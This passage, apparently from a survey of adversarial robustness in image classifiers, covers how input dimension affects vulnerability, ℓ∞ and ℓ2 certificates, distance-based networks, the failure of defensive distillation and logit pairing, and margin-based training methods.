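Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the result to deep ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on, and zero otherwise. The weights are random with mean zero, so the cross terms in the square of this sum vanish on average. At a unit with n inputs, the weight contributes a factor of 2/n to the path's mean square and the ReLU contributes 1/2, which multiply to 1/n.

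This is also the probability of choosing that connection in a random walk that starts at the logit and moves backwards, following a random incoming connection from each unit. The walk must end at some pixel, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1. If the connections treat all pixels alike, each pixel's share is 1/d. The derivative's typical size is therefore 1/√d, regardless of the network's depth or width.

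The proof assumes that weights are independent between layers, are uncorrelated within a unit and have a variance of 2/n. It also assumes that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs independently of the weights. These assumptions are good approximations at initialisation, but they no longer hold after training. The theorem does not cover residual networks, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principle to apply.

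Average pooling is an exception, because it gives each of its n inputs a fixed weight of 1/n instead of a random weight of about 1/√n. In theory, a network that used only average pooling to shrink its images would not become more vulnerable as d grew. On CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks that used max-pooling or skipped positions, but less robust than the theory predicts. Their gradients were about ten times as large after training as at initialisation.

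The theorem describes the gradient at a typical input. Dirksen and colleagues proved that the steepest slope depends on the norm in the same way for very wide random ReLU networks without biases. In these networks, the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is √d times the ℓ2 constant, up to a fixed factor.

### Whether the growth survives training

To test trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained networks with the same number of parameters at every size. After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, which increases eightfold over this range. The networks trained on larger images were also more vulnerable to attack, although accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size.

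Adversarial training weakened this dependence on d as the training perturbations became stronger, until the dependence disappeared at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Networks for all four image sizes then had the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability.

The vulnerability of the larger networks was avoidable. A classifier could average each block of copied pixels and then apply a network trained on the 32 × 32 images. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can change each average by at most ε, so this classifier is exactly as robust on the enlarged images as the original network is on the small ones. Ordinary training did not find such a solution, although one was available at every size.

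Real high-resolution images also contain detail that copied pixels lack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore took 256-pixel photographs from ImageNet, sorted them into 12 classes and made smaller versions. After ordinary training, vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way as before. But adversarial training achieved much better trade-offs on the originals than on the smaller images, so the extra pixels must have contained information that a robust classifier could use.

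### What an ℓ2 certificate covers

For any perturbation of d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The ℓ2 norm of an input change equals its ℓ∞ norm if only one value changes, and equals √d times its ℓ∞ norm if all d input values change by the same amount. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74.

A common radius for ℓ2 certificates on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.14. It covers an ℓ∞ change of only 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Covering an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius about 12 times as large. For an ImageNet image, which has more input dimensions, the same ℓ2 radius covers an ℓ∞ change of only 0.09/255. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, because an ℓ2 perturbation can be concentrated in a single input value.

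A bound L₂ from spectral norms therefore implies that an ℓ∞ attack of size ε changes the output by at most √d · L₂ · ε. How pessimistic this is depends on the gradient. If only 100 of its 3,072 entries are nonzero and these are equally large, its ℓ1 norm is 10 times its ℓ2 norm, rather than the worst-case √3,072 ≈ 55 times. If the entries resemble independent Gaussian noise, as they do at initialisation, the ratio is about 44. This is only 20% below the worst case, so the weak ℓ∞ guarantee then mostly reflects real sensitivity.

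For some MNIST images, no ℓ2 certificate could be large enough to cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The certificate would need a radius of 8.4, but about 5% of MNIST images lie within an ℓ2 distance of 4.06 of an image of a different digit, and no classifier can be correct throughout a ball of radius 8.4 around both images. Yet networks designed for the ℓ∞ norm can certify more than 93% of test images at this budget.

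Controlling the ℓ2 norm may still help against ℓ∞ attacks in practice. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional, so penalising one also reduced the other. But this pattern is empirical and does not provide a certificate.

### Networks built for ℓ∞

One could instead limit the ℓ∞ norm of every layer, which is the largest row sum of absolute values in the weight matrix. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that computing this norm takes a single pass over the matrix, whereas the spectral norm needs the power method. However, row sums are large in wide layers. With 1,000 inputs and He initialisation, a typical row sum is about 36, compared with a spectral norm of about 2.8 for a square matrix. Reducing every row sum to 1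 forces the average absolute weight down to 0.001 or less, which makes it hard for a unit to respond strongly to any single input.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum with a distance. Each of their neurons has a parameter vector w and a bias b, and computes

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

By the triangle inequality, moving x by at most ε in the ℓ∞ norm changes its ℓ∞ distance to w by at most ε. This holds for every neuron in a layer, so the layer's output vector also moves by at most ε in the ℓ∞ norm. A network of such layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz in this norm at any depth, and its certified ℓ∞ radius is half the logit margin. The construction is specific to ℓ∞. If N neurons computed ℓ2 distances instead, each output could change by ε, and the output vector could move by √N · ε in the ℓ2 norm.

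These networks can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm on a bounded region, with layers only slightly wider than the input. But they are hard to train, because a neuron's output depends only on the coordinate where its input differs most from w. In early tests, a whole pass through the data updated fewer than 1% of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore started with the ℓ8 norm, to which all coordinates contribute, and raised the exponent gradually before switching to ℓ∞ for the last passes. Training required no adversarial examples and took about as long as training an ordinary network of the same size.

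### What ordinary ℓ∞-Lipschitz networks cannot certify

A year later, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, explained why earlier ℓ∞-Lipschitz networks had done so badly. They studied networks whose row sums are at most 1 and whose activations act on each unit separately with a slope of at most 1. Such networks struggle with simple logical functions.

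The logical OR of d inputs, each 0 or 1, gives label 0 to the all-zeros point and label 1 to the d points with a single 1. Any two of these d + 1 examples are 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. If each logit is minus the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest example of its class, both logits are 1-Lipschitz and every example has a logit margin of 1. This certifies a radius of 1/2, the largest possible.

In an ordinary Lipschitz network, the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most 1. Starting from all zeros, switching on input i alone changes a first-layer unit by at most |wᵢ|, so the sizes of the d changes, measured separately for each input, add up to at most 1. A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of first-layer units, so the sizes of its d changes also add up to at most 1. The same bound holds for every later layer, up to the logits.

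For two logits, the changes add up to at most 2, so at least one of the d switches changes the gap between them by no more than 2/d. If the network labels both points correctly, the gap must change sign at that switch. The margin is then at most 1/d at one of the two points, and the certified radius there is at most

1/(2d).

For an input as large as an MNIST image, this is 0.0006 instead of 0.5. Adding layers or changing the activation does not help. Zhang and colleagues proved the same limit for every non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, including AND and the majority vote. Their result is broader than Huster and colleagues' earlier proof about |x|, which covered only ReLU networks.

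The theorem limits these networks' certified robustness, not their actual robustness. Scaling down a ReLU network until every row sum is at most 1 shrinks its logit margins but, like the rescaling described earlier, leaves its input-space margins unchanged. A network that is robust up to almost 0.5 can therefore have a certificate of only 0.0006. Zhang and colleagues expect that tighter Lipschitz bounds would avoid the problem but make certification slower.

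A distance neuron avoids the limit because it can compute a maximum. For inputs between 0 and 1, the neuron with w = 0 and b = 0 outputs the largest input. Switching any one input from 0 to 1, with the others at 0, raises the output from 0 to 1, yet an ℓ∞ attack of size ε changes it by at most ε. Two layers of distance neurons can represent any logical function of the inputs exactly. An older design, the MaxMin network, sorts its units in pairs, so it has to build a maximum from pairwise comparisons. For 784 inputs, it needs more than ten layers even to approximate the maximum, but experiments had used at most four.

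Zhang and colleagues also designed SortNet, in which each neuron sorts all its inputs and adds them up with weights that shrink geometrically. Sorting is slow, so during training they drop inputs at random and take the maximum of the rest, which gives the same result on average. The table shows certified accuracies in percent under ℓ∞ budgets:

| Network | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
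|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 79.0 | 2.0 | – | – |
| ℓ∞-distance network (2021) | 97.7 | 92.6 | 50.9 | 33.3 |
| The same, with two ordinary layers on top | 97.6 | 93.1 | 51.1 | 35.4 |
| SortNet (2022) | 98.1 | 93.4 | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Best ordinary network trained with bound propagation | 98.0 | 93.1 | 54.0 | 35.0 |

Changing the architecture makes a large difference on MNIST at the larger budget, as the theory suggests. The new architecture's lead over bound propagation is small on MNIST and larger on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 2/255, an ordinary network certified with an exact solver reached 60.5%, but checking the test set took about a day instead of eight seconds.

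None of these networks classifies images well by ordinary standards. The SortNet certified at 8/255 labels only 55% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, and on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the best version certifies 9.5% at a budget of 1/255. The theory has no counterpart for ℓ2, where experiments suggest that networks with constrained layers may be expressive enough.

### Is dimension itself to blame?

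Some researchers blame the geometry of high-dimensional space instead of the network. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered inputs in the cube of allowed pixel values and a classifier that assigns less than half of this cube to a given class. Let U be the highest density of that class, where the uniform distribution has density 1. Then a random example of the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

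1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

For a class spread evenly over the cube, an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would make nearly every example vulnerable for any classifier. But U is very sensitive to how much of the cube the class occupies. If the class instead fills a slightly smaller cube, in which each of the 3,072 values uses 99.6% of its range, U rises to about 220,000 and the bound falls below zero. Real classes occupy far less space, so the theorem hardly constrains classifiers of photographs.

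Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the data distribution matters more than dimension. When they enlarged MNIST images by copying pixels, ordinary training produced much more vulnerable networks. But the best robustness any classifier could achieve stayed the same once they adjusted the ℓ2 budget for the larger images, as the averaging construction would suggest.

A linear classifier's sensitivity may not grow with the number of input dimensions, even with ordinary training. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s in MNIST images enlarged to 200 × 200 pixels. The enlargement raised the number of dimensions, d, more than 50-fold, but the perturbations needed to fool the classifier were just as visible as before. This is probably because the classifier spread the weight of each original pixel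 over its copies, so its weights shrank as 1/d rather than 1/√d.

In the experiments on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), robustness generally fell as images grew. However, it was also worse for the smallest images under all but one of the attacks. Some loss of robustness at very small sizes is plausible because shrinking an image removes evidence that distinguishes the classes.

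Dimensions that contain no information can also matter. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) adds grey borders to MNIST images, which increases d but leaves the distance between any two images unchanged. The paper's theory predicts that as the border grows, the ℓ2 size needed for a successful attack shrinks and then levels off. Since the border is the same in every image, a network can fit the training data without becoming insensitive to changes there.

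Another approach keeps the network fixed and limits which dimensions the attacker can use. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, confined attacks to random subspaces, such as a random subset of the pixel values. If s is the share of dimensions available, an attack's success depended almost entirely on

ε · s^(1/q),

where q belongs to the dual norm. An ℓ∞ attacker who controls a tenth of the values therefore needs ten times the budget, while an ℓ2 attacker needs only √10, or 3.2, times as much. The pattern held for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and success dropped sharply only when s fell below about 10%.

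The dual-norm rule predicts this relationship, because a random tenth of the gradient's entries has about a tenth of its ℓ1 norm. Godfrey and colleagues therefore see their result as support for the view that adversarial examples arise because networks are locally linear. The result is harder to reconcile with a purely geometric explanation, in which the number of available dimensions would matter differently. But the experiment varies how many input dimensions the attacker can change within one network, so it does not show that networks with larger inputs are more vulnerable.

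The most direct test on real photographs comes from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026). In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, they reduced high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked many kinds of network, including some designed to be robust. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. Forcing the network to choose a particular wrong class took only a little more distortion, and the extra amount also shrank with resolution.

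Yet the same images did not meet the assumptions of the geometric theorems. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the input space, which is necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from how geometry and data interact or from the networks' architecture. The experiments with copied pixels suggest that the cause is the network and its training, since the added dimensions did not make the task harder.

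## Does a large logit margin mean that the decision boundary is far away?

A large logit margin does not by itself mean that the decision boundary is far away, because the margin indicates distance only when divided by the slope. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 makes every logit margin and the Lipschitz constant ten times as large, but the decision boundary stays where it was.

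The same holds for temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident networks by dividing all logits by a constant T. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues point out in *LiST* (2026) that it changes the probabilities but not the certified radius. With two classes, a logit gap of 5 gives the correct class a probability of 99.3%. With T = 10, the probability falls to 62%, but the input stays the same distance from the boundary.

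### Defensive distillation

A well-known defence owed most of its apparent success to the scale of the logits. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method for compressing large networks into smaller ones. It uses a softmax with a temperature T,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where the z's are the logits. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Defensive distillation has four steps:

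1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These "soft labels" might give an untidy 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
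4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. For 100 images from each dataset, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes by changing at most 112 input values. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, or about 4 of 900 attempts, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unperturbed images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Higher temperatures generally lowered the attack's success rate, which on MNIST was 91% at T = 1, 25% at T = 5 and 1.3% at T = 20.

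Their explanation was that distillation makes the network smoother. At temperature T, the earlier two-class formula for the slope of the probability p gains a factor of 1/T:

p(1 − p) / T × the slope of the logit gap.

Papernot and colleagues therefore concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected the weights to retain this lower sensitivity when the temperature was set back to 1, but acknowledged that the idea needed further formal analysis. Their measurements seemed to support it: the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 of 10,000 without distillation to 7,908 with distillation at T = 100.

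But the logits do not stay fixed. The training loss at temperature T depends on the logits z only through z/T, so the network can fit its labels just as well by making its logits T times larger. The slope of the gap then grows T-fold too, which cancels the 1/T. The soft labels also do not directly push the boundary to move. As Papernot and colleagues point out, the second network's loss is lowest when it reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, and a perfect copy would have the teacher's boundary. They attribute the improvement to real training falling short of this optimum.

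### Why the gradients vanished

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that the absolute values of an MNIST image's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a network distilled at T = 100. This 83-fold increase is close to the predicted factor of 100.

The effect at temperature 1 is easiest to see with two classes and a gap that falls at a constant rate. Suppose distillation enlarges the logits exactly 100-fold:

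| | Ordinary network | Distilled network at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 5 | 500 |
| Slope of the gap | 10 | 1,000 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.0067 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ |
| Slope of the probability | 0.066 | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁵ |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the last two values in the right-hand column to zero. An attack that follows the gradient of the probability then gets a gradient of zero, although the boundary is as close as before. The wrong class's probability rounds to zero for any gap above about 104. This corresponds to a gap of only 1.04 in the ordinary network, so the gradient can vanish even at images where that network gives the correct class a probability of only about 74%.

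Distillation also makes the probabilities steeper at the boundary. The probability of the correct class falls from 99% to 1% over a distance of 0.92 in the ordinary network above, and over 0.0092 in the distilled network. Luo and colleagues show that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, so the Lipschitz constant of the probabilities can be as large as half that of the logits. Almost all of the distilled network's sensitivity is in a thin layer around the boundary, which contains few test images.

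An attack can avoid the rounding by using the gradients of the logits, but one version of the few-pixel attack did this and still failed because it gives every logit equal importance. If changing a pixel raises the target class's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack rejects the change, even though the least likely class has no chance of being predicted. Larger logits make such mistakes more common.

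### What better attacks found

Carlini and Wagner first modified the few-pixel attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which undoes the change of scale. With two other small modifications, the attack made the distilled network assign the class they chose to 96.4% of MNIST images, and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. They had adapted the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison does not show that distillation made the network weaker.

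They followed this a month later with stronger attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a search for the smallest perturbation that reaches a target class t, guided by the difference

(highest logit other than t) − (logit of t).

This difference does not pass through the softmax, so its gradient cannot vanish because of saturation. The attacks succeeded on every image they tried, for ordinary and distilled networks alike. The average perturbations for randomly chosen target classes were:

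| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled at T = 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the required perturbation, though only to about 6/255 per input value. This increase is tiny compared with the growth of the logits.

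The clearest evidence comes from varying the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST. The older attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average ℓ2 distance to the new attack's adversarial examples was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

Adversarial examples made for an ordinary network, without using the distilled network's gradients, also fooled the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner required the wrong class to win by a logit margin of κ on the ordinary network. At κ = 20, nearly all the examples also fooled a second ordinary network, but fooling the distilled network as reliably took κ = 40.

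*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reports that distillation also protects against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of fixed size in the direction given by the signs of the gradient. Carlini and Wagner found that this protection persisted after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. The protection offers little security in practice, since an attacker can take more than one step.

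### Logit squeezing and logit pairing

If large logits give a false impression of robustness, restraining them during training might make a network more robust. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) tested three penalties that do this. Logit squeezing penalises the length of the logit vector. Clean logit pairing penalises the squared difference between the logits of two random training images, which usually belong to different classes. Adversarial logit pairing does the same for an image and an adversarially perturbed copy of it.

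A network can lower all three penalties by shrinking its logits. Suppose an image has logits (4, 0) and its perturbed copy has (1, 0). The squared difference is 9. Dividing all logits by 3 reduces it to 1 but does not move the boundary. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) makes this common scale factor explicit in its analysis of adversarial pairing. The cross-entropy loss opposes the shrinkage, so training must balance the loss against the penalty. Of the three penalties, only adversarial pairing depends on how the logits change when an image changes slightly, so it is more likely than the other two to affect the boundary.

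Kannan and colleagues' initial ImageNet results showed a robust accuracy of 27.9% with adversarial pairing, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. Their attacks took at most ten steps.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, repeated the evaluation with larger steps, more of them, and many random starting points: 10,000 per image on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, under ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10:

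| Training | MNIST, default attack | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default attack | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training on half of each batch | 95.6 | 88.2 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| The same with adversarial pairing | 97.2 | 89.9 | 21.8 | 10.5 |

Squeezing and clean pairing provided almost no real protection. Attacks from a single starting point failed because they got stuck in local maxima of the loss, rather than because of saturation as in distilled networks. Mosbach and colleagues found many such maxima when they plotted the loss around individual images. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example.

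Adversarial pairing kept a small advantage, but Mosbach and colleagues could not rule out that a distorted loss surface explains that as well. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, adding adversarial pairing to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.2 points. The robust accuracy of a network that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) reduced the robust accuracy of another network to 0.6% on the full ImageNet. That network had not been trained with the mixture of pairing and adversarial training that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended, so the result is weaker evidence against their method than it appears.

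Researchers still propose defences that change only the scale of the logits. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence against attackers who can see a network's scores but not its weights. It rescales the logits at random, so the scores vary from one query to the next but the decision boundary doesn't move. An attacker can compensate by repeating queries. With 100 queries per step, the estimated loss closely followed that of the undefended network, so the defence slows the attack but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

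Anyone proposing a method that enlarges margins should therefore at least show that the logits have not simply grown. In *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026), a training penalty increased the average margin on CIFAR-100 by 58%, while the length of the logit vector grew by only 5%, so a common scale factor cannot be the main explanation. However, the margin could also have become more sensitive to small changes in the images, in which case the boundary need not be farther away.

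### When the margin ranks images correctly

Scale is no obstacle when one compares images within a single network, because they all share it. Along the straight line from an image to the nearest boundary point, the gap between the predicted class and its strongest rival falls from the logit margin to zero. Hence

logit margin = average slope along the line × input-space margin.

If the average slope is similar for all images, an image with a larger logit margin is also farther from the boundary. If the slope varies a lot, the image with the larger margin can be the closer one. For example, an image at a distance of 0.02 with an average slope of 100 has a margin of 2, while an image twice as far away with an average slope of 40 has a margin of 1.6. A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent this, because it sets an upper limit on the slope but no lower limit.

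In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if the logit margin and the distance to the decision boundary rank all inputs in the same order. They prove that a network is margin-consistent exactly when, for every attack budget ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates the safe images from those whose predicted class an attacker can change. If the two margins rank a pair of images differently, then for any budget between the images' distances to the boundary, no threshold puts both in the correct group.

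No real network meets this condition perfectly, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close networks come. They estimated each test image's distance to the boundary with an attack designed to find the smallest perturbation, then computed Kendall's rank correlation between distance and logit margin. A correlation of 0.75 means that the two margins agree on the order of 87.5% of all pairs of images. Nearly all the networks had undergone some form of adversarial training:

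| Dataset and norm | Networks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

For most robustly trained networks, the logit margin is a good guide to which images are fragile, and computing it takes only one run of the network. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a margin threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable images wrongly flags between 13% and 33% of the safe ones in the 17 consistent networks, and about 83% in the two exceptions. Attacking 500 images to calibrate the threshold was also enough to estimate a consistent network's robust accuracy on the whole test set fairly well.

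The logit margin threshold for vulnerable images in one network does not apply to another. In one ResNet18, 95% of the vulnerable images had a margin below 11.04, while in another the value was 1.20. A margin of 5 is therefore well within the range that contains most vulnerable images in the first network, but far above that range in the second. The network with the larger threshold was also less robust, with a robust accuracy of 37% against 51%.

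It is not clear why some networks are consistent and others are not. Robust accuracy does not explain the difference, since the exception with a correlation of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 64%, among the highest in the group. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that in consistent networks, the mapping from the input to the last hidden layer preserves distances up to a common factor, at least in directions that lead towards the boundary. This would make the average slope roughly the same for every image. In the networks they examined, the distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example, measured in the last hidden layer, correlated with both margins, as the hypothesis predicts.

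Both exceptions were trained with methods that try to enlarge the input-space margin directly. Their last hidden layers still contained much of the information about distance that their logit margins lacked. Ngnawé and colleagues used 5,000 images to train a small additional network that predicts the distance to the decision boundary from that layer's output, and the correlations rose from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62.

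These results mostly concern networks with some robustness. In an ordinary network, practically every image is closer to the decision boundary than the usual perturbation budget, so no threshold on the logit margin can pick out safe images. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to microscope images of tumours, also treats the distance to the boundary as uninformative in networks without adversarial training.

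The logit margin can still help predict other kinds of instability. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examines 84 training runs of convolutional networks and transformers. Most of the images whose predicted labels flipped under perturbation had small margins. In the convolutional networks, the size of the change in the logits was almost unrelated to the margin (rank correlation −0.02), so smaller changes did not offset small margins. But the study counts label changes under particular perturbations and does not measure the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

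The logit margin is also an unreliable way to detect images that an attacker has already altered. Ngnawé and colleagues found very small margins on their adversarial examples, but their attack searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the margin is zero by definition. An attacker can continue past the boundary, as Carlini and Wagner did when they required a logit margin of 20 or 40 for the wrong class. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open how large a margin an attacker could reach on a margin-consistent network within a fixed perturbation budget.

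## Can networks be trained to keep the boundary far from the data?

A network can enlarge its logit margins just by scaling up its logits, so several research groups have tried to enlarge the input-space margin instead. This has worked, but the gain over adversarial training is small. In a 2023 comparison under strong attacks, the best such method beat adversarial training by 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10. All of these methods approximate the margin, because computing it exactly during training would take far too long.

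### Why the linear case is easy

In a linear classifier with logits w_j · x + b_j, the gap between the correct class c and a rival j has the same gradient, w_c − w_j, everywhere. By the dual-norm rule, the distance to the boundary between the two classes is therefore exactly

(F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q,

and the input-space margin is the smallest of these distances over all rivals. With a gap of 2 and a weight difference of (3, −4), the distance is 2/5 = 0.4 in the ℓ2 norm and 2/7 = 0.29 in the ℓ∞ norm. Support vector machines, a classic type of linear classifier, rely on this formula. They fix the scale by requiring a gap of at least 1 at every training point. The smallest possible margin is then 1/‖w‖, where w is the weight difference, so minimising ‖w‖ maximises it.

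In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so finding the nearest boundary point requires a search. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, point out that for a ReLU network and the ℓ∞ norm this search is a mixed-integer program, which takes too much computation to solve during training. Training also requires the derivative of the margin with respect to the weights, and the margin is the result of that search.

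### Working from the slope at the image

The cheapest approximation treats the network as linear around each training image. Hein and Andriushchenko add a penalty on the slopes of all the gaps to the cross-entropy loss. For n training images and K classes, this cross-Lipschitz penalty is

Ω = (1/(nK²)) · Σᵢ Σ_{l,m} ‖∇F_l(xᵢ) − ∇F_m(xᵢ)‖₂².

Cross-entropy enlarges the gaps while the penalty keeps them flat. Like cross-entropy, the penalty ignores any function that one adds to every logit.

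On CIFAR-10, the perturbations needed to change the predictions of a 32-layer residual network were two to three times as large with this penalty as with weight decay or dropout (which switches off random units during training). The attack used to find them relied on a linear approximation, so it may have missed smaller perturbations. The penalty slightly reduced accuracy and made training ten times slower. In networks with one hidden layer, it did not significantly improve the certified radii on CIFAR-10. Hein and Andriushchenko did not report robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget or compare the residual network with an adversarially trained one.

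Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, use the linear formula directly. For each rival class j, their loss is

max{0, γ − (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / ‖∇F_c(x) − ∇F_j(x)‖_q},

which falls to zero once the estimated distance reaches a target γ. They also apply the loss to hidden layers by taking the gradient with respect to a layer's output instead of the image. Networks with margins at several layers did better in their tests than networks with a margin at the input alone. However, a large distance in a hidden layer means little if the earlier layers stretch small input changes. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) makes this point, and describes a method that forces the middle layers to bring points closer together.

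To save computation, Elsayed and colleagues treat the slope in the denominator as a constant when they update the weights. The update is therefore calculated to raise the logit gap, without accounting for changes in the slope. It can favor doubling all the logits, even though this leaves the ratio unchanged. On MNIST, the full calculation, which includes changes in the slope, gave almost the same accuracy.

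The evidence for robustness is weak. On ImageNet, the margin-trained network had 44% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.1, compared with 33% after ordinary training. But this attack is far from the strongest available, since it leaves an ordinary network with 33% accuracy even at such a large perturbation. On MNIST, one of the margin networks did better than an adversarially trained network, but again only against this attack and its iterated version.

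The linear approximation can also be badly wrong. Suppose the gap at an image is 4 and its slope there is 5, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.8. If the slope rises to 100 at a distance of 0.05 and stays there, the true distance is less than 0.09. Training can make this error worse, since flattening the network in a tiny region around each training image raises the estimate without moving the boundary. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* describes a more accurate but slower alternative, which repeats the linear approximation at a series of points on the way to the boundary.

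### Training at the nearest boundary point

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, search for the boundary instead of extrapolating to it. Let d(x) be the length of the shortest perturbation δ* that changes the label of a correctly classified image. Their objective is to minimise

Σ max{0, d_max − d(x)}

over those images, plus an ordinary loss on the misclassified ones. The threshold d_max stops training from enlarging margins that are already big enough.

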